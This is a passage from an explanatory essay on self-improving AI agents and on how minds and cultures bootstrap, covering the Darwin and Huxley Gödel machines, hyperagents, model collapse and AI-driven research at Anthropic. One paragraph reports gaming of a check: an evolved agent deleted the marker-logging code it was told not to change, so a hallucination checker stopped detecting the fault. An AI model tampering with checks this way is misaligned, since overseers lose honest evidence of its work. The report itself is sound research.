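After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is probably the better estimate, because picking the agent with the best score on 50 tasks partly selects for luck.

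The improvements were practical ones that a human programmer might have made. Agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some children scored below their parents but had descendants that did better than any earlier agent. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops in score.

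To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions.

| Version | Best on SWE-bench | Best on Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

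In one version, the original agent made every change, so better agents couldn't use their skill to produce better children. The success rate on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the gain didn't require the improver to improve. Without the archive, the gain was only 3 points. This fits Kelly's landscape, since a lineage that can return to an older, weaker ancestor can escape a local optimum. But the table compares individual runs, and there are no figures for how much results varied between runs of the reduced versions. For the full system, three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

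A lineage can also raise its score without getting better at the task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents. When its record of previous steps grew long, the model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of using the tool. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model had imitated a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another scored 2 after two modifications in its lineage, because it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The fault remained, but the checker could no longer detect it. These agents couldn't see the checking code, and agents that could see it cheated in this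 way more often.

### Ranking agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent with a high score will be a good parent. Wang and colleagues tested that assumption and built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants instead of its own score. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word *clade* for an ancestor and all its descendants.

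Suppose that agents A and B have three descendants each, and that every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Tasks its descendants solve | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28, 29, 31 | 118 of 240 (49%) |
| B | 24 | 30, 36, 42 | 132 of 240 (55%) |

A is the better programmer, so a system that ranks agents by their own scores would favour it as a parent. But A's descendants have hardly improved on it, while B's best descendant solves 42 tasks. Perhaps A's scaffold contains tricks for particular tasks that interfere with further changes, and B's contains a good way of testing changes.

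Wang and colleagues call their measure *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP. For an agent *a*,

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*b*)]

where *U*(*b*) is the proportion of tasks that agent *b* solves. The maximum is over every *b* in the clade of *a*, including *a* itself, when the budget runs out. The E stands for expected value, because the same agent could have had different descendants. CMP therefore depends on the budget and on the rules for choosing parents as well as on the agent.

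This value isn't available in advance, so the system estimates it by dividing the number of tests the clade has passed by the number it has taken. That gives 49% for A and 55% for B. The estimate is an average, while the definition uses the best member's score, but the system reduces the difference by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. If B and its two weaker descendants had taken only 20 tests each, with the same success rates, the clade would have passed 72 of 120 tests, or 60%, which is closer to its best member's 70%.

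To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from the range of success rates that would fit the record of its clade (the agent and its descendants), then picks the agent with the highest number. A clade that passed 6 of 10 tests has a wider range than one that passed 65 of 100, so it sometimes draws the higher number. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad child early. It adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

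Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine in a restricted setting. In this setting, only the final agent's performance counts, tests are repeatable, every modification uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. The proof doesn't cover the CMP estimate their actual system uses.

Kelly asked how minds differ in evolvability, and this work comes closest to measuring it because it records what particular ancestors produced. Wang and colleagues used the finished family trees from three systems to compare a prediction for each agent with the best score among its descendants. The third system was the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), built by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues in 2025. SICA always modifies the best agent so far. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions that use more tests.

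| Prediction based on | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The agent's own score (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The clade's record (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variance in its best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues calculated the clade's record from the other branches of the family, leaving out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have revealed the result they were trying to predict. If the other branches also do well, the ancestor has probably passed on something useful.

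The table is good evidence that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to an agent's descendants, but weaker evidence that ability and evolvability are separate. One reason is that scores from few tests are noisy. An agent that solves half of all such tasks will often score from 43% to 57% on 60 of them, and this would weaken the correlation even if good programmers always made the best ancestors. A clade's record pools more tests, so it contains less noise. The three rows also come from three different sets of trees. In the Huxley system, clades with good records get more children, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. On SWE-bench, the unweighted advantage is just 0.51 against 0.44.

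CMP also measures how good a line becomes rather than how much it improves. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks and its best descendant 58%, while another agent solves 20% and its best descendant 50%. The first agent has the higher CMP, although only the second line has improved. Measuring evolvability as the capacity to produce better variants would require comparing how much different agents' descendants improve on them after the same number of attempts.

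Choosing parents by their clades produced better agents. All three systems started at 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. With 800 tests allowed, SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin system 53.3% and the Huxley system 56.7%, though SICA stopped making progress less than halfway through because of repeated errors. The Huxley system used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin system 1,231. On Polyglot, all three started at 20.3%; SICA reached 25.4%, the Darwin system 27.1% and the Huxley system 30.5%. The Huxley system's lead over the Darwin system on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60, and Wang and colleagues give one result per system, with no measure of variation between runs.

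A larger experiment used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that had not been used to evolve it. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people and running on the same model. With a stronger model, GPT-5, the evolved scaffold solved 47.8%, compared with 48.3% for the best SWE-agent entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. Each difference from SWE-agent is a single task, but only the first comparison used the same model for both scaffolds, and there the evolved scaffold was about as good as a leading human design of 2025.

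Wang and colleagues also looked for changes that might help an agent improve itself. They describe one agent that had learned to make several modifications whenever it was told to make one. But much of the code they print for it only reports steps the agent would take, such as installing a missing module, without taking them. Readers can easily think such code does more than it does, so measuring how an agent's descendants perform is more reliable than inspecting its scaffold.

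### Making the improver editable

A coding agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, because its scaffold is code. Getting better at writing poetry wouldn't help an agent in this way. The Darwin system also relies on a human-written procedure for analyzing an agent's failures and choosing what to change, which the agents can't edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Each hyperagent is one editable program containing a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

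The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin system had. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. Their accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people. The 0% is misleading because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would have been right half the time. After people adapted the Darwin system's fixed procedure to the new tasks, it did about as well as hyperagents, with no statistically significant differences.

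The more important experiment tested whether a better meta agent is also better at improving agents for a different job. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper and robotics tasks and had them produce agents that grade solutions to math olympiad problems. They measured *improvement@50*, the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one found in 50 rounds, during which the meta agent couldn't change.

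| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the ability to improve agents transferred more than the ability to do the earlier jobs. Agents from the adapted Darwin system showed no such transfer. This is some of the best evidence that an artificial lineage can become more evolvable in a way that carries over to a new problem. The bacteria that returned to old forms did not show that kind of carryover.

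Some of the evolved meta agents kept a history of scores and wrote notes for their successors. In one note, an agent wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer was too harsh and a later one was better balanced, and recommended combining them. These records are like the cook's notebook in the soup example, except that the lineage of agents started keeping them itself.

But the size of the gain again depends partly on the answer format. The starting grader scored zero because it used the wrong one, and the earlier runs on papers had begun with the same fault. An evolved meta agent may have been better at noticing and correcting it. The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, lineages that started from evolved hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, the earlier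 evolution helped a lineage improve faster at first but didn't raise the score it could eventually reach, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Sharing traits between lineages

In a family tree, a useful invention on one branch is missing from the others unless it also arises there. Bacteria and sexually reproducing animals can partly avoid this problem by exchanging genes. Software agents could in principle share anything they have written or learned.

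In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) selected two parents at a time and gave each the other's code changes, logs and failures. They chose parents by multiplying each agent's success rate by the square root of its *novelty*, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbours solve. For example, an agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent with a success rate of 40% and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the less successful but more novel agent becomes a parent.

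With equal numbers of agents, the groups scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin system. The groups' best agent on SWE-bench drew on 17 ancestors, and the Darwin system's best drew on 9. Of nine important tools that appeared during the runs, the groups' best agent had eight and the Darwin system's best had five, although the other four had appeared elsewhere in its tree. In five trials, Weng and colleagues inserted a bug into an agent. An agent paired with a healthy relative fixed the bug in 1.4 rounds on average, while one working alone took 5.

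The groups started at 20.0% on SWE-bench, but we can't credit the whole rise to self-modification, because the researchers switched to a stronger model for the last third of the run. Comparing the two systems is fairer, since both got the same upgrade.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of comparison to the Huxley system. An agent can compare its results on two tasks, at least one of which it failed, to look for a common weakness. When it fails a task, it can also study how an agent from another lineage handled that task. It then adapts the useful behaviour to its own scaffold instead of copying the other agent's code.

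A comparison narrows down the cause of a failure. Suppose a task depends on five parts of a scaffold, and one of them is faulty. An agent that changes one of the five at random picks the faulty part a fifth of the time. If the same fault made it fail a second task, and the two tasks share only two parts, the agent can choose between those two and be right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that under such assumptions comparisons make a successful repair more likely. However, their model gives each part one correct state, regardless of the states of the other parts. This is like the NK model with *K* at 0, where no lineage gets stuck, so the proof doesn't show how comparisons would help on a rugged landscape.

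With a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved scaffold reached 96.9% when moved to a stronger model. A lineage at that level might keep improving, but further gains would be hard to detect on Polyglot because so few tasks remain unsolved.

### Predicting which changes will help

All these systems write a change and then test whether it helps, which uses most of their budget. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, gave hyperagents a forecasting program that predicts how each task will turn out after a proposed change. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and can revise the change once. The system tests the child regardless of the final forecast, so it can learn from wrong predictions. Every few rounds, a meta agent rewrites the forecasting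 program, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts later results better.

Over 40 rounds on Polyglot, the best score so far averaged 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. Forecasting takes extra computation, however, and its advantage fell from 46% to 11% when both methods used the same amount. On 166 coding tasks not used in selection, the median agent from the forecasting runs solved 22 more than the starting agent, compared with 9 more for the median agent from ordinary hyperagent runs.

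The forecasts seem to have improved. The rewritten forecaster beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons on later changes. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time, although comparisons from the same run aren't fully independent. Xie and colleagues also found that a forecaster evolved on papers and robots helped on mathematical grading. A system that could accurately predict how its changes would affect its descendants would have something close to CMP before producing any of them, but these forecasts cover only one generation.

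### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

In nearly all of this work, the scaffold evolves while the model stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues' results for the Darwin system show how much each can matter. On Polyglot, the original scaffold solved 14.2% of tasks with the model o3-mini, and 80 rounds of self-modification raised this to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold gave 32.0%, and the evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points to that. But on SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. So an evolved scaffold may transfer well to a new model or add almost nothing, depending on the model and the task.

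The word "self" is also not always accurate. In the Huxley experiments on SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications while the smaller GPT-5-mini attempted the test tasks. A strong mind improving the tools of a weaker one isn't bootstrapping, because the improved agent may still be less capable than the one that improved it. The Darwin system's SWE-bench run is a better example, since the same model did both jobs and several generations in a row contributed to the gain. Measured by success on such tasks, this is bootstrapping in the strong sense, though the chain was short and the model stayed fixed.

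### Systems that train on their own output

A model can also change itself by training on its own output. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, the model's accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers and 73.0% for a model about 30 times larger. People had supplied the correct answers, so the selection among the model's candidates relied on outside information, as in Ashby's amplifier.

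Training a model on its own output without selection tends to make it worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models deteriorate over generations when each trains on text from the one before, an effect known as *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 500 documents and each generation writes 1,000 documents for the next. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, and once the fact is gone no later generation can recover it. In the 2024 experiment, keeping a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

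Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that collapse depends on throwing old data away. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate instead, the *n*th generation's data make up only 1/*n* of the total and add about 1/*n*² as much error as the first. Since 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … is about 1.64, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's. Developers usually keep their old data, so collapse is less of a threat than it first appeared. Even without collapse, improvement still requires some way of telling good output from bad.

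Two experiments from 2025 show how much it matters that a model's answers are checked reliably. In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model invented programming problems and learned from trying to solve them, while a computer ran the code to find the correct answers. The model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by about ten points without any further problems from people. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model set mathematical questions for another, and the second copy's most common answer to each question was treated as correct. Scores rose at first, but as the questions got harder, the proportion of these answers that were really correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds, so the model was increasingly training on its own errors.

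A model can also learn to write better training material for itself. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write notes on a passage and train on them, then rewarded it when the notes helped it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. After training on its own notes, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 46.3% after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But as it learned new passages one after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem that modularity reduces in organisms.

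Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models with this training were more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but the same models without it solved more problems when each had hundreds of tries. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the same year that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found.

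Few published examples show a system helping to train the next version of the model it runs on. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write and test programs, found a faster way to do one calculation, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

### Comparing types of mind

Each family tree started with a single agent built around a language model. Its descendants have different tools, memories and ways of working, but they all use the same kind of model. The Huxley results suggest that such agents differ in how good their descendants become, which gives some support to the claim that evolvability differs between lineages. However, none of these experiments compares lineages of different types.

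Comparing types of mind would require ancestors with different organisations. One tree might start from a language-model agent, and another from a system that searches for programs without a language model. Both would need the same budget and the same rules for choosing parents, and researchers would have to repeat each tree many times, because one lucky early mutation can shape a whole tree. Choosing the tasks would be harder, because coding problems favour minds that have read a lot of code. Measuring each tree's gain on several unrelated sets of tasks would make the comparison fairer.

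It would also have to use tasks whose answers a program can check or people have already judged, as the existing experiments do. A lineage of agents can become very good at such tasks without getting better at choosing worthwhile goals or judging unsettled arguments. If it did get better at those things, its score wouldn't reflect the improvement, so the system would have no basis for selecting the improved agents.

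The rules outside the agents matter as well. People decided what to test, how to choose parents in the main experiments, and when to stop. Removing the archive alone eliminated most of the Darwin system's progress. The lineage's evolvability therefore comes partly from this outer system, much as the slime mould's route came partly from the maze. In Kelly's terms, the researchers built a platform from which the best agents emerged.

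## How new minds have been produced so far

Coding agents have rewritten themselves under rules that people wrote, whereas the first minds evolved without a designer. Natural selection produced ravens, octopuses and people from animals with simple nervous systems. Chalmers and others take this as evidence that intelligent engineers could build a mind too.

### What evolution shows about difficulty

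*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines a weakness in the argument from evolution. Human-level intelligence might evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a billion billion, in a universe so large that this still happens a few times. In either case, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so learning that it evolved on Earth doesn't tell us which kind of universe we are in.

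How much this weakens the argument about engineers depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Some hold that a person's existence is evidence for a universe with more people, which here means one where intelligence evolves easily. If they are right, the argument survives. But the same rule would have made us almost certain, before anyone looked, that the universe is crowded, and many philosophers find that absurd. Others hold that we should treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who exist. On that view, the evolution of intelligence on Earth is very weak evidence that it evolves easily.

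Some evidence avoids the selection effect. We would be here to ask the question even if crows and octopuses had never evolved complex learning, so the fact that they evolved it separately suggests that it evolves fairly easily from the nervous systems their ancestors had. This evidence can't show how improbable the earlier steps were, such as the origin of neurons, because our own ancestors took those steps too. It also doesn't cover the step from ape to human, which happened in only one lineage. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument moderately at most, and on some views not at all.

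They also estimated that copying evolution by simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. Even the lowest figure is at least a million times what the largest computing clusters of 2026 can do. If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, one simulated Earth wouldn't be enough. Engineers therefore need a shortcut, and evolution's success doesn't prove that one exists.

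The timing of evolution provides another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter worked out what the timing would look like if intelligence depended on very improbable steps. Take one step with an average waiting time of 100 billion years, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. It happens in time on about 5% of such planets. On those planets it is almost equally likely to happen at any point in the 5 billion years, so its average date is halfway through. If intelligence needs two such steps, then on the planets where both happen, their average dates are one third and two thirds of the way through, even if one step is a hundred times as hard as the other. With *n* hard steps and a habitable period of length *T*, the average gap between steps, and between the last step and the end, is

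*T*/(*n* + 1)

Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and may remain so for about another billion. That remaining time is consistent with our evolution having required four or five hard steps, and researchers have proposed candidates such as the origin of life and the origin of cells with a nucleus. If people have just completed the last of five steps, the other four fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. There is only about a 0.5% chance that any of those four happened in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Most of the unlikely steps would then be ancient, and an engineer who starts with working computers doesn't have to repeat them. The exception is the last step, which may be whatever separates people from chimpanzees.

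In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from taking it. They attribute the long delays to the environment. For most of Earth's history, for example, the air contained too little oxygen for large, active animals. On this account, people evolved roughly when conditions first allowed it.

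If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the 4 billion years of evolution was a wait for suitable conditions rather than a search for a design, so its length is a poor measure of how hard minds are to evolve. But they propose this as an alternative explanation and have not proved that the steps were easy. They suggest looking for traces of extinct lineages that took the same steps, and studying the atmospheres of other planets.

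### Culture that accumulates

Human brains have changed little in the last 35,000 years, but what people can do has changed enormously. The usual explanation is *cumulative culture*, in which each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it, until people have skills that nobody could have invented alone. Teachers don't make new brains, but a person who can read and calculate is a changed version of one who can't. Teachers therefore produce successors under the definition that includes changed versions of a mind.

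Some other animals can also pass on what they learn. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro released homing pigeons in pairs from the same place. After each pair had made several flights, the researchers replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over five generations, the routes became more direct than those of pigeons that flew alone or always kept the same partner. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a machine that released peanuts if they fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months.

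The pigeons improved on the routes they inherited, but no route can be shorter than a straight line, so the improvement had a limit. The chimpanzees learned something that people had invented for them. For reasons like these, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is unique in being *open-ended*, while many other systems accumulate changes for a while and then level off. Their examples include leafcutter ants, whose young queens take some of their colony's farmed fungus to start a new colony, so the crop has kept changing over millions of years. They attribute the open-endedness of human culture to an ability to imagine and communicate an unlimited range of possibilities, including long sequences of goals within goals.

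A small model shows how accumulation differs from open-endedness. Suppose a group invents 10 techniques in each generation and forgets 10% of its existing ones. Its stock stops growing at 100, because it then loses as many as it gains. If better teaching cuts the loss to 1%, the limit rises to 1,000. The limit disappears only if inventions increase with the stock, as when people combine old techniques into new ones. A group that adds 2% to its stock in each generation and loses 1% keeps growing. No finite record can prove that human culture can grow without limit. We know only that it has grown for much longer, and in many more directions, than anything we have seen in another animal.

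Culture can also improve things that nobody understands. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became much faster along the chain, but the fifth person was no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. When people could also pass on a written theory, they often inherited a half-right one that led them to try fewer arrangements. François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the general claim that culture can improve things without understanding in 2021, after finding that people's skill at technical reasoning helped their chains to improve. But the wheel experiment shows that a chain of people can produce something that none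 of them understood well enough to design.

### Whether individuals or societies do the bootstrapping

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used culture to argue against Good's explosion. He pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. If anyone does, he argued, the achievement will belong to a civilisation that has been accumulating tools and knowledge for thousands of years. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would be one more contributor to that civilisation and couldn't replace it. He added that science already improves itself, because its discoveries provide better instruments and computers for making the next ones. Yet he thought it advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

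Yudkowsky replied the same year that a civilisation depends on the brains in it. Chimpanzees living among people have access to much of human culture but don't become scientists. He also objected that science has never improved the brains of scientists, so its history can't show what would happen if researchers could make better researchers.

People with similar brains have made stone tools and travelled in space, tens of thousands of years apart, which supports Chollet's view. On the other side, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from the late 1940s as though she were a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, and others learned many more signs, but none came close to a human child's use of language. Brain and culture seem to multiply each other's effects, so neither achieves much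 without the other, and the result can't be divided into a share for each.

An AI could also be hard to classify as either a mind or a civilisation, because a program can run as a million copies that write notes for each other and divide up the work. Chollet's argument shows that a lone mind without shared notes or divided work would probably achieve little, but it doesn't show that an AI has to be alone or that its society must include people.

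In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new social unit, not from a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. The authors think the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself is almost certainly wrong, and they expect the next explosion to come from mixtures of people and AI agents that copy themselves, split up a task and recombine the results.

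Later studies have cast doubt on two parts of this history. Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's work for the claim that primate intelligence increased with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Evans and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who gave 699 people a range of tasks in small groups. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' scores, and it was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried this again in 2017 and found that the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups.

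Their newest evidence comes from *reasoning models*, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In January 2026 Junsol Kim and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, examined the written reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Much of it reads like a conversation in which one voice proposes an answer, another objects, and they settle on something. When the team rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, the models increasingly wrote in this style. Making a model's reasoning more conversational also made the model more accurate. Evans and colleagues conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems.

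If accuracy rises when researchers amplify the conversation, then conversation can help, but it may account for only part of the advantage. In a better test, Kim and colleagues found that models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues. But dialogues contain more objections and corrections than monologues, so the checking may matter more than the number of voices. The models had also learned from human text, in which people often argue in dialogue, so their conversational style isn't independent evidence that minds must work this way.

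The voices also all come from one network. People can correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, but even separately trained language models tend to choose the same wrong answers, and several voices in one model should be even less independent. If one model arguing with itself counts as a society, so does the machine Good imagined, since it would presumably check its own ideas. The claim that only societies bootstrap would then rule out almost nothing.

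### Networks grown on a platform

Making a language model resembles the work of Kelly's platform-builder in some ways. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a network containing billions of random numbers. The program feeds the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every number slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the network can converse and write code. Nobody chose any of the numbers, and researchers have to investigate a finished network to find out how it works.

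The makers still decide a great deal. They choose the architecture, the text and the rule for adjusting the network's numbers, and afterwards they train the network further on examples of good answers. This is close to Turing's child machine, in which an experimenter provides some of the structure and education provides the rest. The makers can also predict some of the results, but not every ability. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used test runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to forecast GPT-4's average error at predicting text. On one reasoning test, however, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

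Kelly's own example in The Technium, the web and Google, has partly held up. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and the web supplied most of the training text. But people deliberately collected that text, built the data centres and ran the training, so the platform needed much more work from its builders than Kelly's description suggests.

### Family trees of models

Developers rarely start from random numbers, because it is much cheaper to train a finished model a little more. The result is a *fine-tuned* model with a known parent, and other people may fine-tune it again. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied these models the way biologists study related organisms. They collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and connected the models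 into family trees. For each model they recorded traits such as its licence, its languages, its task and the text of its documentation.

Related models resembled each other more than unrelated models did, so the traits were heritable. But siblings were more alike than parents and children, the opposite of what random mutation produces. Suppose a parent has 100 yes-or-no traits and each child changes 10 of them at random. Each child then differs from its parent in 10 traits, while two siblings differ in about 18, because they rarely change the same ones. If both children change the same 10 traits, each still differs from the parent in 10, but the siblings are identical. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes to models are fast and directed. Models shifted from many languages towards English only, and from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, sometimes against the terms of the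 parent's licence.

This gives artificial lineages an advantage over living ones, because people can choose the changes instead of waiting for useful ones to arise by chance. But being free to choose changes doesn't mean people can choose good ones, and the study didn't measure whether descendants were better than their ancestors. A model that handles only English may be better for its users even though it handles fewer languages than its parent. The parent models in these trees also supply only their parameters, and people do the rest, so a tree can grow to any size without any model having helped to design another.

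### How much of AI development AI now does

AI companies say this is changing inside their laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives several measurements of what the company's Claude models contribute.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
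| Speedup of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Suggested a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program 4 times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at this job. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, and the alternatives were judged by a Claude model that had seen how the session ended. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

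Each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers what happens if each line of code still requires as much other work as before, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now do less other work per line, or that many of the extra lines matter less.

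Anthropic also let its agents work on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Self-editing agents also do well on problems with a clear score. Choosing which problems are worth attempting is harder to score, and Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in that skill.

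In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5.

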